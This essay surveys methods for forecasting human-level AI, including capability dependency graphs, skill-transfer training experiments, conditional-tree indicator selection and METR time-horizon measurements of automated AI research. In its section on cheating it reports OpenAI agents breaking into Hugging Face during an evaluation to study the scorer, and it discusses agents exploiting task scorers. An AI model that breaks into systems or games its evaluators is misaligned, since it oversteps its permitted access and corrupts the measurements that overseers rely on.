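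With only one base model, many graphs would fit the scores equally well. Using several base models narrows the choice, because the same capabilities and order have to fit all of them while the strengths vary. Jin and colleagues first separate the scores for each base model into independent sources of variation. They then search for the shared graph that best reproduces these sources, and calculate how far the result departs from the last assumption, where zero is a perfect fit.

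The best fit came from four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with a value of 0.04. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because including it made the fit worse. The graph has three nodes, in this order:

general ability → instruction following → advanced mathematics

There is also an arrow directly from general ability to mathematics. The first node matches BBH and a broad knowledge test most closely, and scores on these two follow training compute better than scores on IFEval or MATH do. Each arrow corresponds to part of an equation. For models based on Llama-3-8B, with *z*₁ for general ability, *z*₂ for instruction following and ε for independent influences,

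*z*₂ = 2.76*z*₁ + 24ε.

The large second coefficient means that instruction following varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to general ability. This is plausible, since developers often fine-tune models to follow instructions better.

### How well the graph held up

Jin and colleagues also tested an intervention, fine-tuning base models to do better on IFEval and checking how their mathematics scores responded. The arrow strengths in the table are from the fitted graphs. Google's Gemma-2-9B is not one of the four base models used to estimate the graph.

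| Base model | Arrow from instructions to mathematics | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None fitted | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics improved only on the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues count the experiment as support for the arrow, partly because the graph also gives Qwen the stronger arrows. But the gains are smaller than the graph implies. A point on IFEval adds 0.93 to the instruction-following factor, so the 38-point gain on Llama-3-8B should have raised mathematics by at least

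38 × 0.93 × 0.27 = 9.5 points.

The same sum gives 9.3 points for the smaller Qwen model, which actually gained 5, and 9.5 for the larger one, which gained 3.

One likely reason for the gap is that the second factor measures more than instruction following. Its formula gives MATH a weight of 0.77, not far below the 0.93 for IFEval, so it would correlate with the mathematics factor even if following instructions didn't help with mathematics. The method can't remove this kind of mixture, because even with perfect data it can't distinguish a capability from a combination of that capability and ones earlier in the graph. Jin and colleagues pick the version that best matches particular tests, and the strengths of the arrows depend on that choice.

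Fine-tuning can also act as a common cause, because when done badly it can damage every ability at once. When Jin and colleagues removed models that scored worse on average than their own base model, they found the same general pattern, but the coefficient fell from 2.76 to 0.59 and the measure of misfit rose to 0.13. Some of the apparent dependence of instruction following on general ability may therefore have come from bad fine-tuning that lowered both. Jin and colleagues also point out that developers may choose Qwen for mathematical projects because it responds well to them, which would distort comparisons between base models.

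The order of the nodes is only partly stable. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, they still found the arrow from instruction following to mathematics, but the first node became a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. In a test with school and university subjects, college mathematics came first, ahead of elementary and high-school mathematics. College mathematics is not plausibly a prerequisite for elementary mathematics, so an early position in such a graph doesn't make a capability a prerequisite for later ones.

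Even the arrow that survived may reflect how the test is scored more than mathematical ability. As Jin and colleagues point out, a model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong form can lose the mark, so better instruction following can raise a MATH score without any improvement in reasoning. An arrow of this kind wouldn't help a forecaster predict when AI will do original mathematics.

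### Training on one skill to learn another

An experimenter who controls the training can avoid many of these problems. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model learns B at least as well from an even mixture of the two as from B alone. The total amount of training stays the same, so training on A has to make up for the training on B that it replaces.

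Their more thorough method gives each arrow a score. Let the gain be the fall in loss on B during training. Then

score of A → B = gain from training on A and B − gain from training on B alone.

Suppose B is writing questions in Spanish and the model starts with a loss of 3.00. These figures are invented.

| Training, 600 steps in each case | Final loss on B | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish questions only | 2.00 | 1.00 | – |
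| Half Spanish questions, half English questions | 1.90 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| Half Spanish questions, half tax rulings | 2.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

English questions get an arrow to Spanish questions with a strength of 0.10, and tax rulings get none.

A faster method trains on A alone and draws an arrow if the loss on B falls at all. If 600 steps on tax rulings reduced the loss on Spanish questions from 3.00 to 2.95, this method would give the rulings an arrow with a strength of 0.05. It doesn't test whether the same time spent on B would have helped more. But it needs only one training run per skill, while the thorough method also needs one for every pair. For 34 skills, the fast method takes 34 runs and the thorough one takes 595.

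In an experiment similar to this example, Chen and colleagues trained one model only on Spanish question writing and another on equal amounts of question writing and question answering in Spanish and English. The second model saw a quarter as much Spanish question writing as the first, but ended with a 4.1% lower loss on that task. In an artificial logic puzzle, a model learned the third step of a chain of reasoning in 35.9% fewer training steps when it was also trained on the first two.

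The arrows don't always follow the logic of the subject. On a set of three-digit sums, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit. An expert would draw that arrow the other way, because the tens digit can depend on a 1 carried from the ones column, while the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens column at all. Arrows from training experiments show which skills help a network learn others, but not which skills are necessary, and they may not match the order in which people would teach the same skills.

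The definition of a skill has a large effect on the graph. Using the fast method, Chen and colleagues divided three collections of text into skills and counted how many of the possible arrows appeared:

| Collection | What counts as a skill | Share of possible arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, instructions for a chatbot | Type of instruction, such as "edit" or "list" | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions, a wide set of language tasks | Category of task | 42.7% |
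| Pile of Law, legal documents | Source of the document | 3.9% |

The graph looks like a dependency map only when some capabilities help others but many do not. If nearly all of them help each other, the graph gives no order, and if almost none do, there is little to map. Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows also depended on how capabilities were divided, since merging two similar ones changed how many arrows flexible memory had. With test scores, a researcher can at least measure the effect of dividing the subject differently.

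These experiments are the best evidence against the objection about scale. Every run starts from the same model and uses the same amount of training, so differences in model size or age can't produce an arrow. TaskWeb, a similar graph of 22 language tasks from the same year, allows extra training on A, so its standard is looser. Chen and colleagues also used a graph from a model with 125 million parameters to choose training data for one with 1.3 billion, which suggests that some arrows still hold in a model ten times larger.

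The experimenter, however, controls the training text, not the capability. Training on English questions may improve performance on Spanish ones, and vice versa, because both sets teach the model what a question looks like. The shared content would then be a common cause, and teaching the model the first skill another way might not improve the second. Testing single pairs can also miss an AND gate. If C needs both A and B, adding either one alone may not help, and the method would draw no arrow from A or B to C. Checking every group of three among 34 capabilities would take 5,984 more runs.

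### Capabilities that no existing model has

All these methods rely on differences between models or training runs. If every model scores zero on a test, its scores can't correlate with anything. The methods also can't detect a capability that every model has. Deployed models normally have fixed weights, so their scores can't show what would become possible if a network kept learning. Continual learning could therefore be a bottleneck for HLMI without appearing as a factor in any of these studies.

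Training experiments have a similar limit. To test whether a skill depends on another, researchers need examples of the skill and a way to measure progress on it. They can get both for writing questions in Spanish, but both are much harder to get for running a company over several years.

Some evidence suggests that patterns among weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using simple tests and models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth curve, predictable from small models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and finds that capability on this scale rises steadily over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute. A general score can therefore be a useful indicator even if it doesn't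 show whether one capability depends on another.

But the weaker models in these predictions could already do the tasks to some extent. The causal graph is less dependable, even among existing models. When Jin and colleagues tested the formula linking their instruction-following factor to IFEval on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller member of the Qwen family, its predictions were worse than guessing the average. A causal link that holds for a few base models of similar size is weak evidence about machines that don't exist yet.

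Researchers could test a dependency map estimated from test scores by drawing its arrows using only models released before a certain date, then checking whether later models acquired their new skills in the predicted order. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* does something similar for scores, predicting newer models' missing results from older models' results and a few known scores. Scale alone could produce the predicted order, so researchers would also need to improve the earlier skill by itself and see whether the later one improved too.

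## Conditional trees: choosing indicators by how much they would change a forecast

A forecaster can choose indicators without a full dependency map. Cremer and Whittlestone chose milestones by their place on the map, but another way is to ask how much each event would change the forecast. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute built an interview method, called conditional trees, around this question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on the risk that AI causes human extinction.

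A tree starts from an "ultimate question", such as whether HLMI will arrive by 2035. An expert gives a probability for it and then proposes earlier events that could change that probability. For each event, the expert estimates how likely it is and what the forecast would become if it happened. The organisers keep the events with the largest expected effect on the forecast.

### Calculating the expected change

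Let *U* be the ultimate outcome, *c* the nearer event and *p* the probability of *c*. The forecast if *c* doesn't happen follows from the other estimates:

P(*U* | not *c*) = [P(*U*) − *p* × P(*U* | *c*)] / (1 − *p*)

One simple measure of an indicator's value is the expected squared change in the forecast:

*p* × (change if *c* happens)² + (1 − *p*) × (change if it doesn't)²

Suppose a forecaster puts HLMI by 2035 at 30% and is considering two indicators.

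| | Chance of happening | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 | 40% | 50% | 17% | 0.027 |
| Indicator 2 | 5% | 90% | 27% | 0.019 |

Indicator 2 is less informative than indicator 1. It would nearly settle the question, but it has only a 5% chance of happening, and its absence lowers the forecast by only three points. Indicator 1 moves the forecast by at least 13 points whatever the outcome. However, this ranking depends on indicator 2's small probability, which is hard to estimate. If it were 7%, the two indicators would be about equally informative.

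The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If the forecaster gave indicator 2 a 40% chance, HLMI would have a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, which contradicts the 30% they started with. Forecasters in the study often made this mistake at first, so the survey software checked for it and prompted them to revise their estimates.

### The study on AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Their ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The results therefore don't show which signs of HLMI to watch for, but the same procedure would work for finding them.

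In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked each interviewee for events at successive dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would greatly raise their estimate of the risk. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. Even so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events.

A team that included the three interviewers turned the proposals into 75 forecasting questions. For example, one expert described a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over some important part of their lives. The resulting question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.

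Eight superforecasters then gave quick estimates, spending about a minute on each question. The organisers used these estimates, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose questions for a slower survey. In that survey, the superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each rated a few of these questions, chosen at random.

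McCaslin and colleagues didn't score the answers by squared change. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. If an answer moves a forecast from *P* to *Q*, the change is

*Q* log(*Q*/*P*) + (1 − *Q*) log[(1 − *Q*)/(1 − *P*)].

They averaged this over the two possible answers, weighted by probability, and divided by the value of learning the ultimate outcome. A score of 5% means the forecaster expects the answer to the question to remove one-twentieth of their uncertainty. The two HLMI indicators above would score 10% and 7%, so their order stays the same.

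The table gives average scores for some of the questions. An AI system is "aligned" if it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, their money, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
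| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens possible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
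| From a platform: OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
| From a platform: a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any platform question. Among questions with deadlines around 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = 0.025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

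The comparison favours the new questions, because the organisers had selected most of them for high scores in the first round. They chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they enjoy it. One popular question, whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster, scored 0.00%. The comparison shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is about extinction, but a less laborious method than 24 interviews might also have beaten the platforms.

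### How much the scores depend on a few people

The two highest scores each depended on one superforecaster. For AI shutting people out, this person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Their answer scored 25% of the maximum, which accounts for about three percentage points of the 3.55% average. The other seven considered the event much more likely, but on average it wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

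With squared change, the same answer would score about 5% of the maximum, instead of 25% with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Squared change counts a move from 0.1% to 10% as ten percentage points, whereas Kullback–Leibler divergence gives weight to the hundredfold increase. Because the superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average, the choice of method strongly affected which questions ranked highest. Without this question, the new questions for 2030 would average 0.8% instead of 1.2%, still well above the platform questions' 0.1%.

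The ratings weren't stable either. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick and slow scores was 0.03. Every score for deep-learning revenue was zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the slow round. The organisers had used the quick scores to help decide which questions went into the slow round. One question, about AI buying goods on its own, ranked in the bottom half of the quick round and was included in the slow round by random choice. The experts then scored it second among the 2030 questions, so some of the discarded questions may have been better than the ones the organisers kept.

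The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average and preferred different indicators. They considered the absence of aligned, highly capable AI by 2070 the most informative, while the superforecasters expected to learn little from it. How informative an indicator is therefore depends on a person's existing beliefs. For people who disagree, McCaslin and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much closer an answer is expected to bring two forecasts. It can be negative, because some answers would push the forecasts further apart.

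Even this comparison assumes that both people find the question relevant. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that people who disagree may divide the problem into different parts. A question central to one person's reasoning may then have no place in another's. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), disputes about catastrophic AI risk often concern the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

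Separate scores can also count the same information twice. Two indicators that both reflect growing compute may each look useful, but the second adds little once the first is known. To account for this, seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. If all four events happened, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as before, and if none did, 0.3 times as likely. Each added question doubles the number of combinations, so a full conditional tree has to stay small.

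### Outcomes so far

None of the 13 new questions in the slow survey has reached its deadline; the earliest is 2030. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking the participants for new forecasts as the answers become known, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened the ultimate question and four of the best indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

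The earliest deadline in the full set of 75 questions is 2026, for a question the slow survey left out. It requires at least two of three developments, including commercial use of at least three apps written entirely by AI, and agreement by more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers that they couldn't do their current work without AI. Checking the latter would require surveying those researchers.

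A question can also resolve "yes" before its deadline. The 2030 question on deceptive AI requires only that a top laboratory publicly report that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour. A report of deception in a staged safety test might satisfy that wording. The expert who proposed the question had described a deployed system doing something bad, followed by an investigation that rules out a mistake. An early "yes" could therefore be much weaker evidence than the expert had in mind.

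### Informative events and causal prerequisites

McCaslin and colleagues allowed indicators that have no causal effect on the ultimate outcome. For example, experts' judgement that a deadly pathogen would be cheap to make doesn't affect its cost, but it is useful because it reflects facts about biology and technology.

A win for AI in a mathematics competition might raise many people's forecasts for HLMI, but it fails the intervention test, because banning AI from the competition wouldn't delay HLMI.

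A prerequisite for HLMI can be nearly uninformative as an indicator. HLMI requires working data centres, so the forecast would fall to zero if they disappeared. But if they have a 99% chance of operating through 2035, learning that they did raises a 30% forecast only to 30.3%. The expected squared change is 0.0009, about a thirtieth of the value for indicator 1. For a necessary capability with a 50% chance of arriving in time, the expected squared change would be 0.09, because its arrival would double the forecast to 60% and its absence would rule HLMI out. A bottleneck on a dependency map is therefore a good indicator only while people are seriously unsure whether it will be overcome.

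### What else makes a good indicator

The formula has no term for lead time, so the arrival of HLMI itself would score highest as an indicator, even though it gives no warning. The experts' ratings suggest that this is a problem in practice, since the questions for 2040–2070 scored 5.9% on average and those due by 2030 scored 0.63%. Anyone who needs five years to prepare should exclude events likely to come later than that before ranking the rest.

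People also have to be able to agree on whether the event happened. Many of the study's questions leave this to expert panels that don't exist yet. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for ambiguity and a four-point grade from "bad" to "great". This can catch unclear wording, but a clear question may still measure the wrong thing.

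An indicator is less useful if outsiders can't see it. A company could shut down a power-seeking system and tell nobody. If only half of these shutdowns became public, a lack of reports could mean either that no shutdown had happened or that a company had kept one secret.

Developers can also make an indicator less informative by training for it. Suppose indicator 1 is a high score on a test, and companies train their models for that test without making them better at anything else. A high score becomes more likely but is weaker evidence of HLMI. The table shows how hidden results and training for the test would affect indicator 1.

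| Version of indicator 1 | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 17% | 0.027 |
| Half of the cases stay hidden | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0.010 |
| Training for the test doubles the chance of a high score | 80% | 33% | 17% | 0.004 |

An indicator loses more than half of its value if half of the cases are hidden, and most of its value if systems are trained for the test. These requirements also conflict. A fixed public test is easy to see and score, which also makes it easy to train for. Paid work in ordinary businesses is harder to imitate but slower to measure, and its results depend on prices and company policy as well as AI's abilities.

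### The "no fire alarm" argument

Even an event that changes many people's forecasts may not lead them to act together. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is near. He cites a psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room and a student who was alone responded 75% of the time. People in a group hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish if the others don't think there is a fire.

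A fire alarm removes that fear. *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But people who hear an alarm know that everyone else has heard it too, so they can leave without embarrassment. An alarm may therefore empty a building even if its value of information is low, while an indicator with a high value may produce no common response because people can't tell what others have concluded from it.

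Yudkowsky used the argument against people who proposed waiting until AGI was closer to begin work on its dangers. He added that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, sometimes even to scientists working on them. If he is right, people who wait for general agreement may start too late.

The history of proposed signs supports him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that many people thought would show AGI was imminent. AI systems have since reached these benchmarks, but few people concluded from any of them that AGI was imminent. McCaslin and colleagues' survey also supports him on extinction. For every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. Only three of the 13 questions in the main survey ranked in the top half for both superforecasters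 and experts.

One reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI has had the opposite history, since it has seemed ten years away for decades. This is a fair objection to a general rule that experts expect technologies to arrive later than they do. But it doesn't make expert opinion a useful warning, because a warning repeated for decades is no more useful than no warning.

Another reply, suggested by a reader of the essay on LessWrong, is that people could build an alarm. Conditional forecasts are one way to try. If prominent optimists and pessimists publish what they would believe after a certain event, each will know what the others are committed to when it happens. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. A shared list of conditional forecasts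 would at least show in advance which events both sides take seriously.

Governments and companies could also agree on how to respond to a particular event without agreeing that AGI is near. For example, they could commit to outside inspections once AI systems can complete a certain kind of research project unaided. They would still need to write the condition clearly and choose someone to decide when it has been met, since a company that wants to avoid inspections has a reason to deny it.

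## Watching the milestones of automated AI research in 2025 and 2026

An agreement to act once AI can do a certain kind of research depends on someone measuring how close AI is to doing it. Companies and outside groups now publish such measurements for one part of the map, the steps from AI that writes code to AI that runs research. These steps get so much attention because AI that does AI research could make every later milestone arrive sooner.

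### What would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked specialists which milestones they expected on the way to automated AI R&D. The study appeared in March 2026, but the interviews took place in August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

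Seventeen of the 25 described much the same route, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally completes whole research cycles. Twenty-two discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view.

| Milestone | Times named |
|---|---|
| Coding ability, including longer unaided tasks | 8 |
| Demonstrations, such as AI discovering an algorithm or training a model by itself | 5 |
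| Productivity growth, until companies no longer need researchers | 3 |
| A measured speed-up of researchers' work, for example tenfold | 3 |

This list does not count longer tasks separately, but four interviewees called them a key measure of progress. Some answers were very specific. A professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A doctoral student wanted it to propose a new post-training method and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters.

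The counts are too small to rank the milestones, and only one person sorted the answers. A more useful result is that fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Most indicators that companies and evaluators publish concern carrying out research.

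### How METR measures the time horizon

METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*].

A task of length *h* has a 50% chance of success, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. In April 2026 the leading horizon was about 12 hours at 50% success and an hour and a half at 80%. Those figures fit a *k* of about 2/3, because a task one-eighth as long as *h* then has a 1/(1 + (1/8)^(2/3)) = 80% chance of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore dependable only on much shorter tasks.

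| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four readings come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January edition. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A single model's value therefore depends on the edition. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein from January, before *Time Horizon 1.1* came out, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes.

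METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The January edition put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year, while later estimates of about four months imply 8-fold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January edition, put the new rate at about 10-fold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand as fast.

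One of Field and colleagues' interviewees guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away and assumed that each doubling would take four months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in spring 2027. By March 2026 it was already at least 16 hours, so at most 1.3 doublings remained, which would take about five months at the same rate.

### What a doubling means

Doublings of the time horizon are comparable only if each one is about equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that range in the two years between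 GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years compared with progress since.

The human times are uncertain too. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, and where nobody did, it uses an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

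A forecaster can therefore trust the slope of the chart more than its height. But most forecasts of automated research need both, since they predict when time horizons will reach a certain length. A 2.3-fold error moves that date by almost five months if horizons double every four months. The slope would also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, because the longest times would then be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

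### The ceiling and the effect of cheating

By May 2026, METR considered any time horizon measured above 16 hours unreliable, because its test set had too few tasks of that length. Adding more is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The cost is proportional to task length. If horizons double every four months, an evaluator trying to stay ahead would need 128-hour tasks eight months later, at four times the cost.

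Cheating makes the readings ambiguous even below the ceiling. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that exploits the scorer of a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it hasn't shown that it can't. Suppose a model solves 40% of 8-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. With *k* at 2/3, the curve gives these horizons:

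| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate at 8 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 4.4 hours |
| As missing data | 50% | 8 hours |
| As success | 60% | 14.7 hours |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the scoring rule alone could shift the result by the equivalent of seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If newer models cheat more often, the rule also changes the slope, which is otherwise the most reliable part of the measurement.

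METR updated its time horizon measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, which allows METR to measure longer time horizons but makes the measurements less certain.

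Task length is also weak evidence about work outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge workforce, although the chart is based on software engineering tasks.

### Code written by AI and research led by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Interviewees named this milestone most often, but it is now close to useless as an indicator because it can rise by less than 20 percentage points.

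AI's share of the code doesn't show that AI has replaced human work, either. Engineers merged about eight times as much code as in 2024 and still wrote just under 20% of it themselves, so each wrote up to 1.6 times as much as before. AI may have added a great deal of new code without taking over any of the old work.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure closer to research, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings, so more generous ratings could look like an increase in the work Claude leads.

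The index may share the weakness of the code figure. Suppose researchers at a company lead 100 projects, and AI then makes it easy to run 35 minor projects that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, although the researchers are doing the same work as before. To rule this out, Anthropic could publish the number of projects that people lead, or weight each project by its contribution to the next model.

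OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% unaided. Whether OpenAI has reached its goal depends on whether its definition counts tasks that needed human intervention.

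Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares figures on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google with METR's chart. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to selection, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can score, and these are tidier than most real ones. The comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence of a slowdown. Employees give better systems harder jobs, which can keep the measured success rate down while ability rises.

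### Trials on unpublished research questions

In an independent trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't have read the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

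Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge work on their own question harshly. But the trial tested whether an expert would accept the research, which the other indicators don't measure. METR's November update reports similar results. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, a routine part of METR's own research, and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

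These results fit the division that fifteen of the interviewees made. One of them, at a large technology company, had already proposed a suitable indicator, a test of how well models judge research ideas in a field they weren't trained on.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct indicator is whether AI itself is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside attempt to measure this within a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

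METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
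| The same, across other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Including unreleased models makes a large difference, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit an account in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself.)

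The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. This estimate is the weakest part of the assessment, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without its AI. METR also thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

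The faster progress may be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It had too little data to tell whether progress on a fourth, a test of machine learning tasks, had accelerated.

### The missing link between code and progress

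The indicators would give very different impressions of the same company to someone who saw only one of them.

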